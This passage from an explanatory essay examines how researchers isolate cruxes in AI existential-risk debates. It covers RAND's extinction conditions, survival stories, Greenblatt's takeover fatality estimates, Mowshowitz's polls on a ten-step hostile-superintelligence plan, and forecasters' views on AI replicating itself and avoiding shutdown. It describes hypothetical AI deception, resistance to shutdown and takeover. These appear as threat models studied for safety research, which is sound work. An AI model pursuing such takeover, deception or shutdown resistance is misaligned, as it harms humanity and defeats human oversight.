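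They concluded that AI could cause human extinction only if it had four things: the objective of doing so, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human support. Vermeer gives a practical reason for the last requirement. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to keep pursuing survivors after society had collapsed.

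Cotra gives the same reason as Heninger, that an AI that killed everyone too soon would destroy itself. To avoid that, the AI would have to be able to last indefinitely. Vermeer's reason applies even to an AI with no interest in surviving, but such an AI would only have to last until the remaining people died. A large stock of spare chips, solar panels and robots might be enough for that. Someone could therefore agree with Lee that AI won't be able to run a chip industry within the next 50 years and still think it could meet RAND's condition much sooner. The condition fits some methods of extinction less well than others. The greenhouse gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, so an AI that had released enough of them could stop working and people would still die out.

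AI wouldn't have to manage without people after a catastrophe short of human extinction. An AI that started a nuclear war would do immense harm even if it stopped working the same day. An AI could also take power and keep people working, as Cotra acknowledges. Lee's forecast is therefore no reason to expect people to stay in charge.

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a critique of RAND's analysis, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that conquerors rarely need to kill many people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked over anything else, and it could hire people with stolen money until it had capable robots. The comparison supports the claim that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction.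 It is weaker evidence that an AI could take control, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and an AI would need a comparable way to make resistance look hopeless.

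## Which other premises about AI risk have been isolated?

Self-sufficiency is one premise among several. Cappelen and colleagues provide a convenient list of others in their survival stories, of which there are four.

In two of the stories, the first premise is false because AI never becomes extremely powerful. In a *technical plateau* the science turns out to be too hard, and in a *cultural plateau* humanity bans the research. In the other two, AI does become extremely powerful, but the second premise is false because it doesn't destroy humanity. In *alignment* the AI's goals give it no reason to destroy people, and in *oversight* people reliably detect and disable any system with goals that do.

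Each story has to hold for a few thousand years, and Cappelen and colleagues see a serious obstacle to each. AI is attracting a great deal of talent and money, which counts against a technical plateau. A ban needs the whole world to agree, even though everyone gains by cheating. Even an AI that is indifferent to people may compete with them for resources or resist their control. Oversight has to be nearly perfect because small risks accumulate. A one-in-a-thousand risk of destruction each year adds up to a 95 per cent chance over 3,000 years.

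### From stories to probabilities

The four stories work like layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail. Cappelen and colleagues multiply the four chances of failure, each given the failures before it, much as Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises. They give several invented characters:

| Chance that each story succeeds if those above it fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
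|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6% | 22% | 48% | 66% |

The alignment fan and the cultural plateau fan nearly agree on the chance that neither plateau will save humanity, although their names suggest that they disagree about a ban. The alignment fan puts that chance at 72 per cent and the cultural plateau fan at 66.5. If both suppose that extremely powerful AI has arrived, the alignment fan puts the chance of destruction at 30 per cent and the cultural plateau fan at 72, so the gap between their estimates of destruction grows from 26 points to 42. They should therefore be discussing what such an AI would do.

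Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5 per cent. Someone who gives the plateaus an 80 per cent chance of working must give alignment and oversight together more than 75 per cent to get below that figure. This is a useful check on a confident optimist, but Soares's complaint about Carlsmith's six premises applies here too. Giving each story a 50 per cent chance leaves a risk of about 6 per cent with four stories, but only 0.4 per cent with eight.

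Each line of the table assumes that the earlier stories have failed, and readers may draw conclusions from that. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the more likely causes of a ban, so if there is no ban, AI may never have done anything alarming, or it may have done so and people ignored it. Alignment looks much more promising in the first case.

They also use an imagined case to question whether preventing accidents always helps. In 2030 a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the device and destroys humanity. They stipulate that losing the city would have led to a lasting ban, which a critic would dispute. They want researchers to plan how to turn an accident or near miss into a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

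### Training an AI to imitate a researcher

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, tried to find out why he and Soares disagreed about alignment by stipulating how the AI is trained. Soares had commented on a draft of Karnofsky's in a document that Soares later published as *Truth and Advantage*, and the two then had a long exchange of messages. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023) summarises the exchange, and Soares reviewed the summary.

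They agreed that an AI is dangerous if it is powerful enough to disempower people, pursues things that are useful for almost any goal, such as resources and not being turned off, and doesn't reliably avoid obviously unacceptable actions, such as releasing a bioweapon. They also agreed that developers who reward AI for ever more impressive results will probably get a dangerous one, since it will learn to avoid only the bad actions its overseers can catch. They disagreed about whether some gentler kind of training could produce a safe AI that does original alignment research.

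Karnofsky chose a training method he considered gentle. Developers train a language model about a thousand times larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to predict text. Karnofsky stipulated that this training alone makes it able to do the work of today's best alignment researchers. The developers then use about ten rounds of trial and reward to make it act exactly as one researcher, Alice, would. They never reward it for results, and both men accepted that a faithful imitation of Alice would be safe.

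He didn't claim that anyone would train an AI this way. He said beforehand that if the method had at least a 20 per cent chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, he thought humanity might get lucky with its first powerful systems. If the chance was 10 per cent or less, he thought humanity would need a breakthrough.

Soares was about 85 per cent confident in the difficulty he was describing. To predict what Alice does when she is stuck on an unsolved problem, the AI has to learn how people get unstuck: they ask what they are really trying to achieve, remove obstacles and keep their options open. These habits are useful for any goal and appear throughout the training text. Alice's decency is harder to learn, because in everyday life a decent person and a patient villain mostly behave alike. For example, neither murders a stranger for money, because even for the villain murder is a poor way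 to get ahead. So the AI becomes effective well before it becomes reliably decent. Its own reflections then lead it into situations unlike anything in its training, where whatever decency it has learned may fail.

Karnofsky identified two possible cruxes. He thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach an AI not to do egregiously awful things. He also thought an AI could do excellent research while being dumb in many ways and never reconsidering its goals. He suspected the second mattered more, because if excellent research did require an AI to reflect on its goals, he would also find it much less plausible that training could reliably prevent awful behavior.

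On that crux, Karnofsky thought Soares should move toward his view if AI systems trained roughly as they were in 2023 produced alignment research as good as some papers Karnofsky listed, while still seeming silly in other ways and showing little sign of reflection. Karnofsky would move toward Soares's view if AI was often the lead author of respectable scientific papers in other fields but had produced nothing like this in alignment. Soares was less hopeful about a clear signal. He regards much of what people call alignment research as hopeless, so the two might read the same papers and both feel vindicated.

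Karnofsky found it unrealistic that an AI could learn to do original research by predicting text, but reasoned that if one did, its training must have included moments that demanded original research. This treats the stipulated ability as evidence about the training. Soares's argument relies on those moments, but someone who merely stipulated the ability would have no reason to think they had occurred.

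Asking whether the AI would be safe also doesn't isolate a single premise. A commenter on *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* gave Soares's argument much less weight than he did but still thought the training process "pretty doomed", because it could fail in several other ways. Soares similarly said that his own estimate of doom is high because there are many routes to it, including the one in his argument.

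### Very capable AI within ten years

Karnofsky and Soares took a very capable AI for granted. Two publications from April 2025 disagree about whether to expect one soon. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, describes AI systems automating AI research and then rapidly transforming the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

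At a two-day workshop in July 2025, people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) then set out what they all accept in a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

Their key stipulation is that someone develops and deploys "strong AGI" within the next decade. They define this as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that the world would then not be normal at all. They also agree that until then AI is a normal technology, or nearly so, because people whose tasks it takes over can move to others.

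The remaining disagreement is mostly about dates. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed the statement gave median forecasts of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect it any time soon, and think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Their agreement about the imagined world is real, but it follows mostly from the definition of strong AGI. If a machine does almost everything better than people and also moves to new tasks more easily, the idea of gradual change loses most of its meaning. Kapoor and Narayanan think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it will need feedback from the real world, which takes time. If it appeared within ten years, they would conclude that their view had failed. They don't say this about strong AGI that arrives slowly, for which their framework might still be useful.

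In the statement, each side said only what it would think in a world that one of them considers likely and the other doesn't, so neither moved towards a compromise. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan have discussed why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

The statement also doesn't establish that they would agree about the danger in that world. The *AI 2027* team think solving alignment is extremely important for strong AGI, because they expect other ways of controlling AI to fail as it becomes superhuman. Kapoor and Narayanan put more trust in those other ways. Kapoor and colleagues don't say whether that trust would hold if strong AGI arrived in 2030.

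Both sides think that by 2027 or 2028 AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard exams for AI systems, and that in 2029 it may still fail at booking a flight. Neither result would therefore show which side is right, and the two sides planned to work together on measurements that would.

### How long a technology takes to build

Cotra expects that AI systems will probably have near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology a year or two after they begin to invent technology faster than people can. Epoch AI points out that this depends on how good the AI is and how hard the spacecraft is to build. People have argued a great deal about the AI's ability but hardly at all about the difficulty of building the spacecraft.

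Epoch therefore proposes to hold the first fixed. A researcher chooses a technology and defines it concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards. The researcher then stipulates what the AI can do and what it needs to run. For example, it might be able to replace any remote worker and run on a single H100, a chip used in data centres. Finally, the researcher estimates how long a given number of these systems would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

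One objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch replies that a weaker AI can set a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. If a billion AI systems as good as top human experts could develop nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion cleverer ones could too. If the expert-level systems couldn't, cleverer ones still might. But that result would still help, because the two sides could then ask which extra ability makes the difference.

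Epoch knows of only one public example. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and found that it could double in size in weeks. If doubling took four weeks, it would grow about 8,000-fold in a year. Binder assumes the robots exist, which is the premise Lee doubts. Lee could therefore accept the whole calculation without changing his median forecast of 50 years for self-sufficient AI. He and Cotra would then know that their disagreement is about the robots, not the solar power system.

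The proposal comes with a short historical record. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space and that gunpowder could not, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years early in working out how three satellites could relay signals around the world. Epoch admits that it picked successes. Both men also showed only that something was possible, not how long it would take, and the third step of the procedure requires estimating a time, which is harder.

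### An AI that cares about people slightly

Some disputes are about what an AI would do after it has won. Yudkowsky wrote MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* to answer people who think a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else in it. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose less than a billionth of the light by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion, which he won't send even though the sum is trivial to him.

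The comparison shows that a low price is not enough. But Yudkowsky's conclusion, as readers quote it in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, is about superintelligences that "don't care about you". Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asks what happens if they care a little.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025, Redwood Research) stipulates that misaligned AI has seized effectively all power and asks how many people would die. An AI with no motive to spare anyone would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of expanding its industry until it boiled the oceans or took the Earth apart. But keeping people alive in shelters would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. A patient AI would lose well under a billionth of its eventual resources to that delay, so even a tiny motive to spare people could be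 enough for it to do so. The motive might come from its training or from a trading partner that wanted humanity to survive, such as an alien civilisation.

He thinks some such motive is about 85 per cent likely, with roughly a 20 per cent chance that it wouldn't help. The AI might be too impatient to accept even a short delay, several AI systems might be racing one another, or the AI might never act on the motive, as people often neglect very minor priorities that would take little effort. People could also die because killing them makes the takeover easier, or because the AI actively wants them dead. If an AI takes over, he estimates a 25 per cent chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die.

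One reader followed the argument and shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions, but put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Ann and Ben's disagreement was similar, since it was mostly about whether S was true. The reader reasoned that an AI would care about people for their own sake only if alignment had gone very well, in which case there would have been no takeover. Only someone who learns of the takeover and asks what must have caused it can make this inference.

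The reader also gave a numerical example of what slight caring might mean, and it reveals an ambiguity. The AI loses 1 unit of value for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it can use as it likes. It would lose as much value by killing eight billion people as by losing eight million stars, so it would give up the solar system to avoid killing them. But if sparing them meant giving up a galaxy of 100 billion stars, it would let them die, even if that galaxy were only a billionth of what it could reach.

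Greenblatt uses "slight caring" differently, to mean that the AI will give up a billionth of whatever it has. In the discussion that followed, a critic argued that a fixed share is an odd thing for an AI to care about, and that large gains normally outweigh slight preferences. Greenblatt answered that even fairly calculating people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. Two people can therefore stipulate that the AI "cares slightly" and reach opposite conclusions, because one assumes it will give up a fixed amount and the other a fixed share of what it has.

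Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, doubts that a takeover would kill about half of humanity, and expects either few deaths or nearly total extermination. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and either they would win early or the AI would finish them off. Armies, hospitals and power grids limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths rise sharply. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also thinks a rogue AI may be too irrational to weigh what it would lose by sparing people.

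Levin expects about 89 per cent of people to die if AI takes over, while Greenblatt expects 50 per cent, but they may mean different things by a takeover. Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that everyone dies or only a tiny remnant survives, an 8 per cent chance that AI kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills less than 1 per cent. These numbers give his 89 per cent if only the first two outcomes, 37 per cent in all, count as takeovers. That would exclude cases where AI seizes power but kills hardly anyone, which Greenblatt includes. If such cases made up 10 of Levin's 63 percentage points, his figure would fall to about 70 per cent.

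Both men say the answer shouldn't much affect what most people do. Greenblatt's reason is that the survivors would still have lost control, and the future would probably be much worse than it could have been.

### Painless extinction

Whether that is a good reason depends on why extinction would be bad. Suppose everyone dies tomorrow, instantly and without warning, so that nobody is afraid, suffers or is left to grieve. If this still seems terrible, the explanation must be something other than suffering.

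Eight billion people still lose the rest of their lives, and nobody lives after them. In a second case, which separates these two losses, everyone now alive has a long and happy life, but nobody has any more children. Someone who finds this almost as bad as the sudden deaths cares mainly about the lost future, while someone who finds it merely sad cares mainly about the people who would have died.

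In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the few survivors of the first could rebuild, and civilisation might then last for a very long time.

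Epicurus would have said that painless extinction harms nobody, since the dead don't exist to be harmed. The usual reply is that death harms people by depriving them of the life they would otherwise have had. On that view, sudden extinction is a disaster on the scale of eight billion early deaths, but it doesn't follow that the loss of future generations makes it worse. Jan Narveson held that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), likewise argues that causing extinction is wrong because of what it does to people who exist, such as making them suffer, die early or despair. Those who do count future lives usually conclude that they outweigh everything else, because there could be so many.

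In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to care about the future that doesn't depend on counting lives. Much of what people do now, such as looking for a cure for cancer, makes sense to them partly because others will come later. In the childless case, they might lose interest in it, and their own lives would go worse. Sudden extinction leaves nobody to lose interest, so this harm occurs only in the childless case.

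These answers determine how much the slight-caring dispute matters. Greenblatt's and Levin's figures differ by more than three billion deaths, which is a large difference to someone who counts only people alive today. But someone who cares mostly about the long future may consider a takeover that spares everyone nearly as bad as one that kills everyone.

When AI is the cause, the painless case must also specify what comes after the extinction. Parfit's second war leaves no civilisation behind, but an AI that had killed everyone might go on to build one. The future would then be lost only if nothing in it were worth having, so two people who picture different successors will disagree about how bad the extinction is even if they agree about everything that happens to human beings.

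## Do people accept the stipulations, and does finding the crux bring them closer?

A thought experiment, such as one about a painless extinction or an AI with one solar panel, is useful only if people reason from what it stipulates. Often they keep doubting the stipulation instead. Even two people who accept it, and so discover what they disagree about, may go on disagreeing for years. The evidence on both points is thin and comes mostly from small or self-selected groups, but it gives some idea of how much to expect from the method.

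### Ten polls about a hostile superintelligence

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, ran Twitter polls in 2023 to find out why many people expect humanity to survive even if a hostile superintelligence gets loose. He asked readers to assume that the AI was already on the internet, was smarter and much faster than people, could copy itself and wanted everyone dead. A commenter later objected that an AI could destroy humanity out of indifference. Mowshowitz answered that he had included the hostile aim so that nobody would argue about it, since "the whole idea is to isolate different objections".

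He also removed the abilities that sceptics tend to dismiss as magic. His AI couldn't make itself more intelligent or invent any fundamentally new technology, and it had to follow a simple ten-step plan that a person could understand. The steps ran from acquiring resources to gaining lasting control and then to human extinction. Readers judged each step assuming that all the earlier ones had succeeded. They could say that it had more than a 90 per cent chance of working, that it would probably work, or that it probably wouldn't.

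The most disputed step required the AI to stop rival AIs from existing. On this step, 48.6 per cent of respondents expected the AI to fail and 43.7 per cent expected it to succeed. Mowshowitz was glad to see this, because he regards the step as the key to the whole plan. Without equally capable rivals, an AI can take as long as it likes instead of having to fight on equal terms. In a final poll on the whole plan, 34.1 per cent favoured the AI and 49.1 per cent did not.

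On those figures alone, the method seems to have worked. Almost the same share of people doubted the whole plan as doubted the step about rivals, which is what would happen if nearly every doubter rejected that step and accepted the rest.

But many readers doubted the rest too. By the last step, they had to assume that the AI controlled the future, had automated all the infrastructure it needed, had essentially unlimited resources and still wanted a world without people. About a third thought people would survive anyway. One of the early steps also got nearly the same result as the first, although by then readers should have assumed that the AI had shown it could gather resources and hire people. Mowshowitz thought they were judging whether an AI could do such a thing at all, not whether this AI could do it after what it had already achieved.

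He concluded that a poll like this can't elicit real conditional probabilities. He also noted that multiplying the results for the ten steps gives the AI much worse odds than the final poll did. From this he inferred that mostly the same 30 per cent or so had doubted each of the last five steps. Perhaps these people didn't believe that anything so capable could exist, or were picturing a different world that still contained many rival AIs.

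The multiplication is weaker evidence than the last step, because the share of people who expect a step to work is not the probability that it works. If 70 people out of 100 accept all ten steps and 30 reject all ten, multiplying the shares gives 3 per cent, even though 70 people expect the plan to succeed and nobody has contradicted themselves. Mowshowitz couldn't check whether the same people doubted each step, because Twitter polls show only totals. He said he hoped to run later polls that would let him look for correlations.

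He admitted that his wording caused some of the doubt. One of the later steps required the AI to automate infrastructure, and readers who thought "nothing new" ruled out the necessary machines would have been right to say the AI couldn't do this. He also acknowledged that his followers are an unusual group, so the polls are better evidence of which steps people doubt most than of how many people doubt them.

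### Disbelieved outcomes in moral dilemmas

Psychologists have met the same problem in experiments on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy man off a footbridge into its path, and the experimenter stipulates that his body will stop it. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov and colleagues, 2018) and *Decisions in Moral Dilemmas* (Shou and Song, 2017) found that people replace stipulated outcomes with their own probabilities. Someone who doubts that a body would stop a trolley may refuse to push because they expect six deaths, not because they think it wrong to kill one person to save five. Alexander's friend, who worried about organ rejection, said that he didn't believe the premise, but a person filling in a questionnaire usually has no chance to say so.

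In the dilemmas people disbelieve an outcome, but in Mowshowitz's polls they disbelieved that earlier steps had succeeded, which distorts their later answers. Suppose a reader gives the AI a 50 per cent chance of stopping its rivals, and thinks each of five later steps would have a 95 per cent chance if it did and none if it didn't. The chance of all six steps succeeding is then 39 per cent. But if the reader can't put the original doubt aside, they will halve each later estimate to 47.5 per cent, and the product falls to about 1 per cent. The calculation counts the doubt about rivals six times, and makes the reader look sceptical about control and infrastructure when their only real doubt is about the rivals.

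Byrnes avoided this by asking the commenter a follow-up question, which revealed the misreading about the solar panel within one more message. A poll could similarly ask readers, before each step, whether they accept that the AI has reached it.

### The cost of a generous stipulation

Mowshowitz also came to doubt that he should have weakened the AI so much. He had done it to show that even a weak version would win, but he feared readers would assume that a superintelligence would have only the few abilities he gave it. They might then see the conflict as a film in which the underdogs have a chance. He thinks a real superintelligence would win much faster and by means nobody had thought of, so a more "realistic" story is less accurate.

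Leaving the stronger abilities in also causes a problem. When someone says that a superintelligence might use nanotechnology, listeners often reply that nanotechnology is impossible and conclude that there is no danger at all. Whoever writes the thought experiment therefore has to choose between giving the AI abilities that readers refuse to believe in and giving it weaker ones that readers will later assume are all a real AI would have.

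Part of this worry applies only to persuasion. Mowshowitz said he was exploring such scenarios only in the hope of convincing people, and for that reason called the exercise perhaps "somewhat dishonest and rather foolish". Two people who only want to find where they disagree can safely stipulate a weak AI, as long as both remember that its weakness is an assumption. For example, Byrnes's AI was as clever as one gifted mathematician, and the commenter never suggested that a superintelligence would be limited to that level.

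### Eight weeks with the other side

Finding a crux should help people agree, or at least know what evidence to wait for. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

The institute had run a forecasting tournament in 2022, in which the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts on many subjects, gave a median of 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other much, although the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments. Some readers blamed this on a lack of serious engagement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in which 22 people had eight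 weeks to engage.

The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, and all had put the chance of extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were safety researchers and others who knew the field, and the organisers expected each to give more than 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested many of the concerned participants. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Every two weeks, each person had a call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's view and looked for cruxes with them.

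They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, left fewer than a million people alive or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

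The sceptics hardly moved as a group; their median rose slightly and their mean fell slightly. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed this to a development outside the project, that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. The project had no control group, but most of the concerned group's fall from 25 to 20 per cent might well have happened without any discussion between the two sides.

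Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written for itself. For example, the sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was technically hard and companies had reasons to be careless. The concerned group knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very difficult. But summarising an argument takes less understanding than seeing why someone finds it compelling, and some participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them.

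The choice of participants may have made agreement less likely. The sceptics had all kept their estimates below 1 per cent through a tournament designed to encourage persuasion, so they were probably harder to persuade than most people. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published an account in *Risk Analysis*, titled *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (2025).

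### How to measure a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that people answered in about ten minutes each and four that they spent about an hour on. All but one concerned events by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated how likely each person must think a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen, using the formula that splits a total risk between the worlds where a premise is true and the worlds where it is false.

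Rosenberg and colleagues score each question in two ways. The *value of information* is how much one person expects to learn from the answer. It depends on how likely the event is as well as how much it would matter, so an event that would terrify someone scores low if they are almost sure it won't happen. With C for the candidate crux and U for the catastrophe, this standard formula from information theory reproduces the project's figures:

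H(p) = −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

Value of information = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))]

H measures uncertainty. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is 0.5. The value of information is the person's current uncertainty about the catastrophe minus the uncertainty they expect to have after learning whether C happened. In one of the project's examples, Alice thinks a catastrophe is 20 per cent likely. She gives a 35 per cent chance that AI will show it can replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and puts the risk at 28 per cent if it does and 15.7 per cent if it doesn't. Learning the answer would move her estimate up by 8 points or down by about 4, and would remove about 2 per cent of her uncertainty on average, which was enough to make it a good question by the project's standards.

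The *value of discrimination* compares how much two people disagree now with how much they will disagree, on average, once they know whether an event happens. A positive value means that they should end up closer together, and a negative value that they should end up further apart. The average depends on how likely the event is, which the two usually disagree about, so the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise.

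An ideal crux would score very high on this measure, but no question in the project came close. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 1 per cent and Bob at 40, but both would say 90 per cent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1 per cent if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, with Alice saying 1 per cent and Bob 44. Learning in 2030 whether it had happened would remove over 99 per cent of their disagreement. Ann and Ben's dispute had nearly this form.

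### The strongest crux they found

The best question for bringing people together was whether ARC Evals (now called METR) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI could devise effective strategies for replicating itself, acquire resources and escape being switched off in the real world. Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The next best question was the top choice for only seven pairs.

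The pair in the middle of the ranking were Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group (both names are aliases):

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

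Blake's odds on a yes are 0.176 and Yael's are 0.460. The geometric mean is 0.285, or a probability of 22 per cent. The expected gap is therefore 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap of 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues give the reduction as 5.35 per cent, or 1.22 points. They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and seem to have applied the resulting percentage to the 22.7-point gap. By either calculation, about 95 per cent of the disagreement remains.

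If the answer were yes, Blake and Yael would end up further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A no would bring them closer, but only because Yael would become less worried. Neither answer would move Blake noticeably toward Yael's view, so they wouldn't meet somewhere in the middle, which is what people often imagine a good crux will lead to.

Yael shouldn't expect the gap to narrow. If she uses her own 31.5 per cent instead of the compromise figure, the average of the two later gaps is 22.7 points, the same as today, because someone who expected to be less worried in 2030 ought to be less worried already. With Blake's 15 per cent, the average is 20.9. The whole expected reduction therefore comes from Blake's greater confidence that evaluators will find nothing, so expecting the gap to narrow means expecting Yael's worries to look exaggerated by 2030.

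The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake. They gave a yes only a 1 per cent chance, but would then put the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent, ten times the usual figure. Rosenberg and colleagues call this kind of event a red flag, because it would matter a great deal if it happened but contributes little to the average, since sceptics hardly expect it. Many of the sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and said a real demonstration would change their minds.

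The measurements are unreliable. The project asked almost the same question about dangerous abilities twice, once for a quick forecast and once for a careful one. The median concerned participant put the chance of a yes at 40 per cent in the quick round and 25 per cent in the careful one. The median risk after a no was 12 per cent in the quick round and about 23 per cent in the careful one. That difference of about 11 points is much larger than the one point by which the question is expected to bring Blake and Yael closer.

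### Questions that would push people apart

Another question asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares, would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6 per cent if they did and rise to 32 per cent if they didn't. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change either way. Riley, a concerned participant who puts the risk at 30 per cent, and Claire, a sceptic who puts it at one in a billion, should expect to disagree slightly more by 2030, because both think the researchers probably won't change their minds, which would raise Riley's estimate.

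One sceptic said these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they didn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them when they changed their minds. Sceptics cared more about whether superforecasters would become worried. For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This could be simple deference, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people see a trusted person's change of mind as a sign that surprising evidence has appeared.

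Apart from those questions about their peers, the two groups shared none of their five most informative questions. The concerned group wanted to know about alignment, dangerous abilities and war between major powers. The sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop technologies capable of causing extinction, whether AI would interfere in an election by itself, and whether developers would have to shut down an AI that sought power. This makes a double crux in Sabien's sense harder to find, because settling what one side is unsure about would often leave the other side's view unchanged.

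People can agree that a question matters and still disagree about which answer is worrying. One of the project's questions was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in any year before 2070. Ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some argued that an AI capable of producing that much growth would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Others thought that growth on that scale would show that people had learned to control AI. The concerned group was itself split six to five, so the disagreement was not simply between the two camps.

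Several popular topics made no difference to the median participant in either group, who wouldn't change their estimate on learning that the American economy had grown by 4 per cent a year until 2030, that AI had become a partisan issue, or that the government required tests before companies released AI systems. A question can fail to change estimates even when its topic matters. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems tend to seek power whatever their goals, but a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate this moved neither group's median, partly because some people thought such papers would be easy to produce.

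Participants also interpreted the conditions differently. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that "if this happens" could mean either supposing the event or learning that it had happened, and they believe most people took it the second way. Learning that a strict AI law had passed might raise someone's estimate of the risk, because governments would probably pass one only after something frightening. People who accept the same stipulation may also picture different events, depending on their general outlook. If told that an AI has resisted being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying powerful governments, while a sceptic may imagine a trivial incident that satisfies the wording.

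Two questions about AI killing increasing numbers of people may show a related effect. In quick forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37 per cent if this happened and 23 per cent if it didn't. In careful forecasts on a similar question, the figures were 17 and 23 per cent, so the deaths lowered the estimated risk instead of raising it. Perhaps people who thought for longer gave more weight to the protective laws that the deaths would provoke, as Cappelen and colleagues do when they describe an accident that leads to a ban. The difference in wording between the two questions could also explain the reversal.

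### Why one question explains so little

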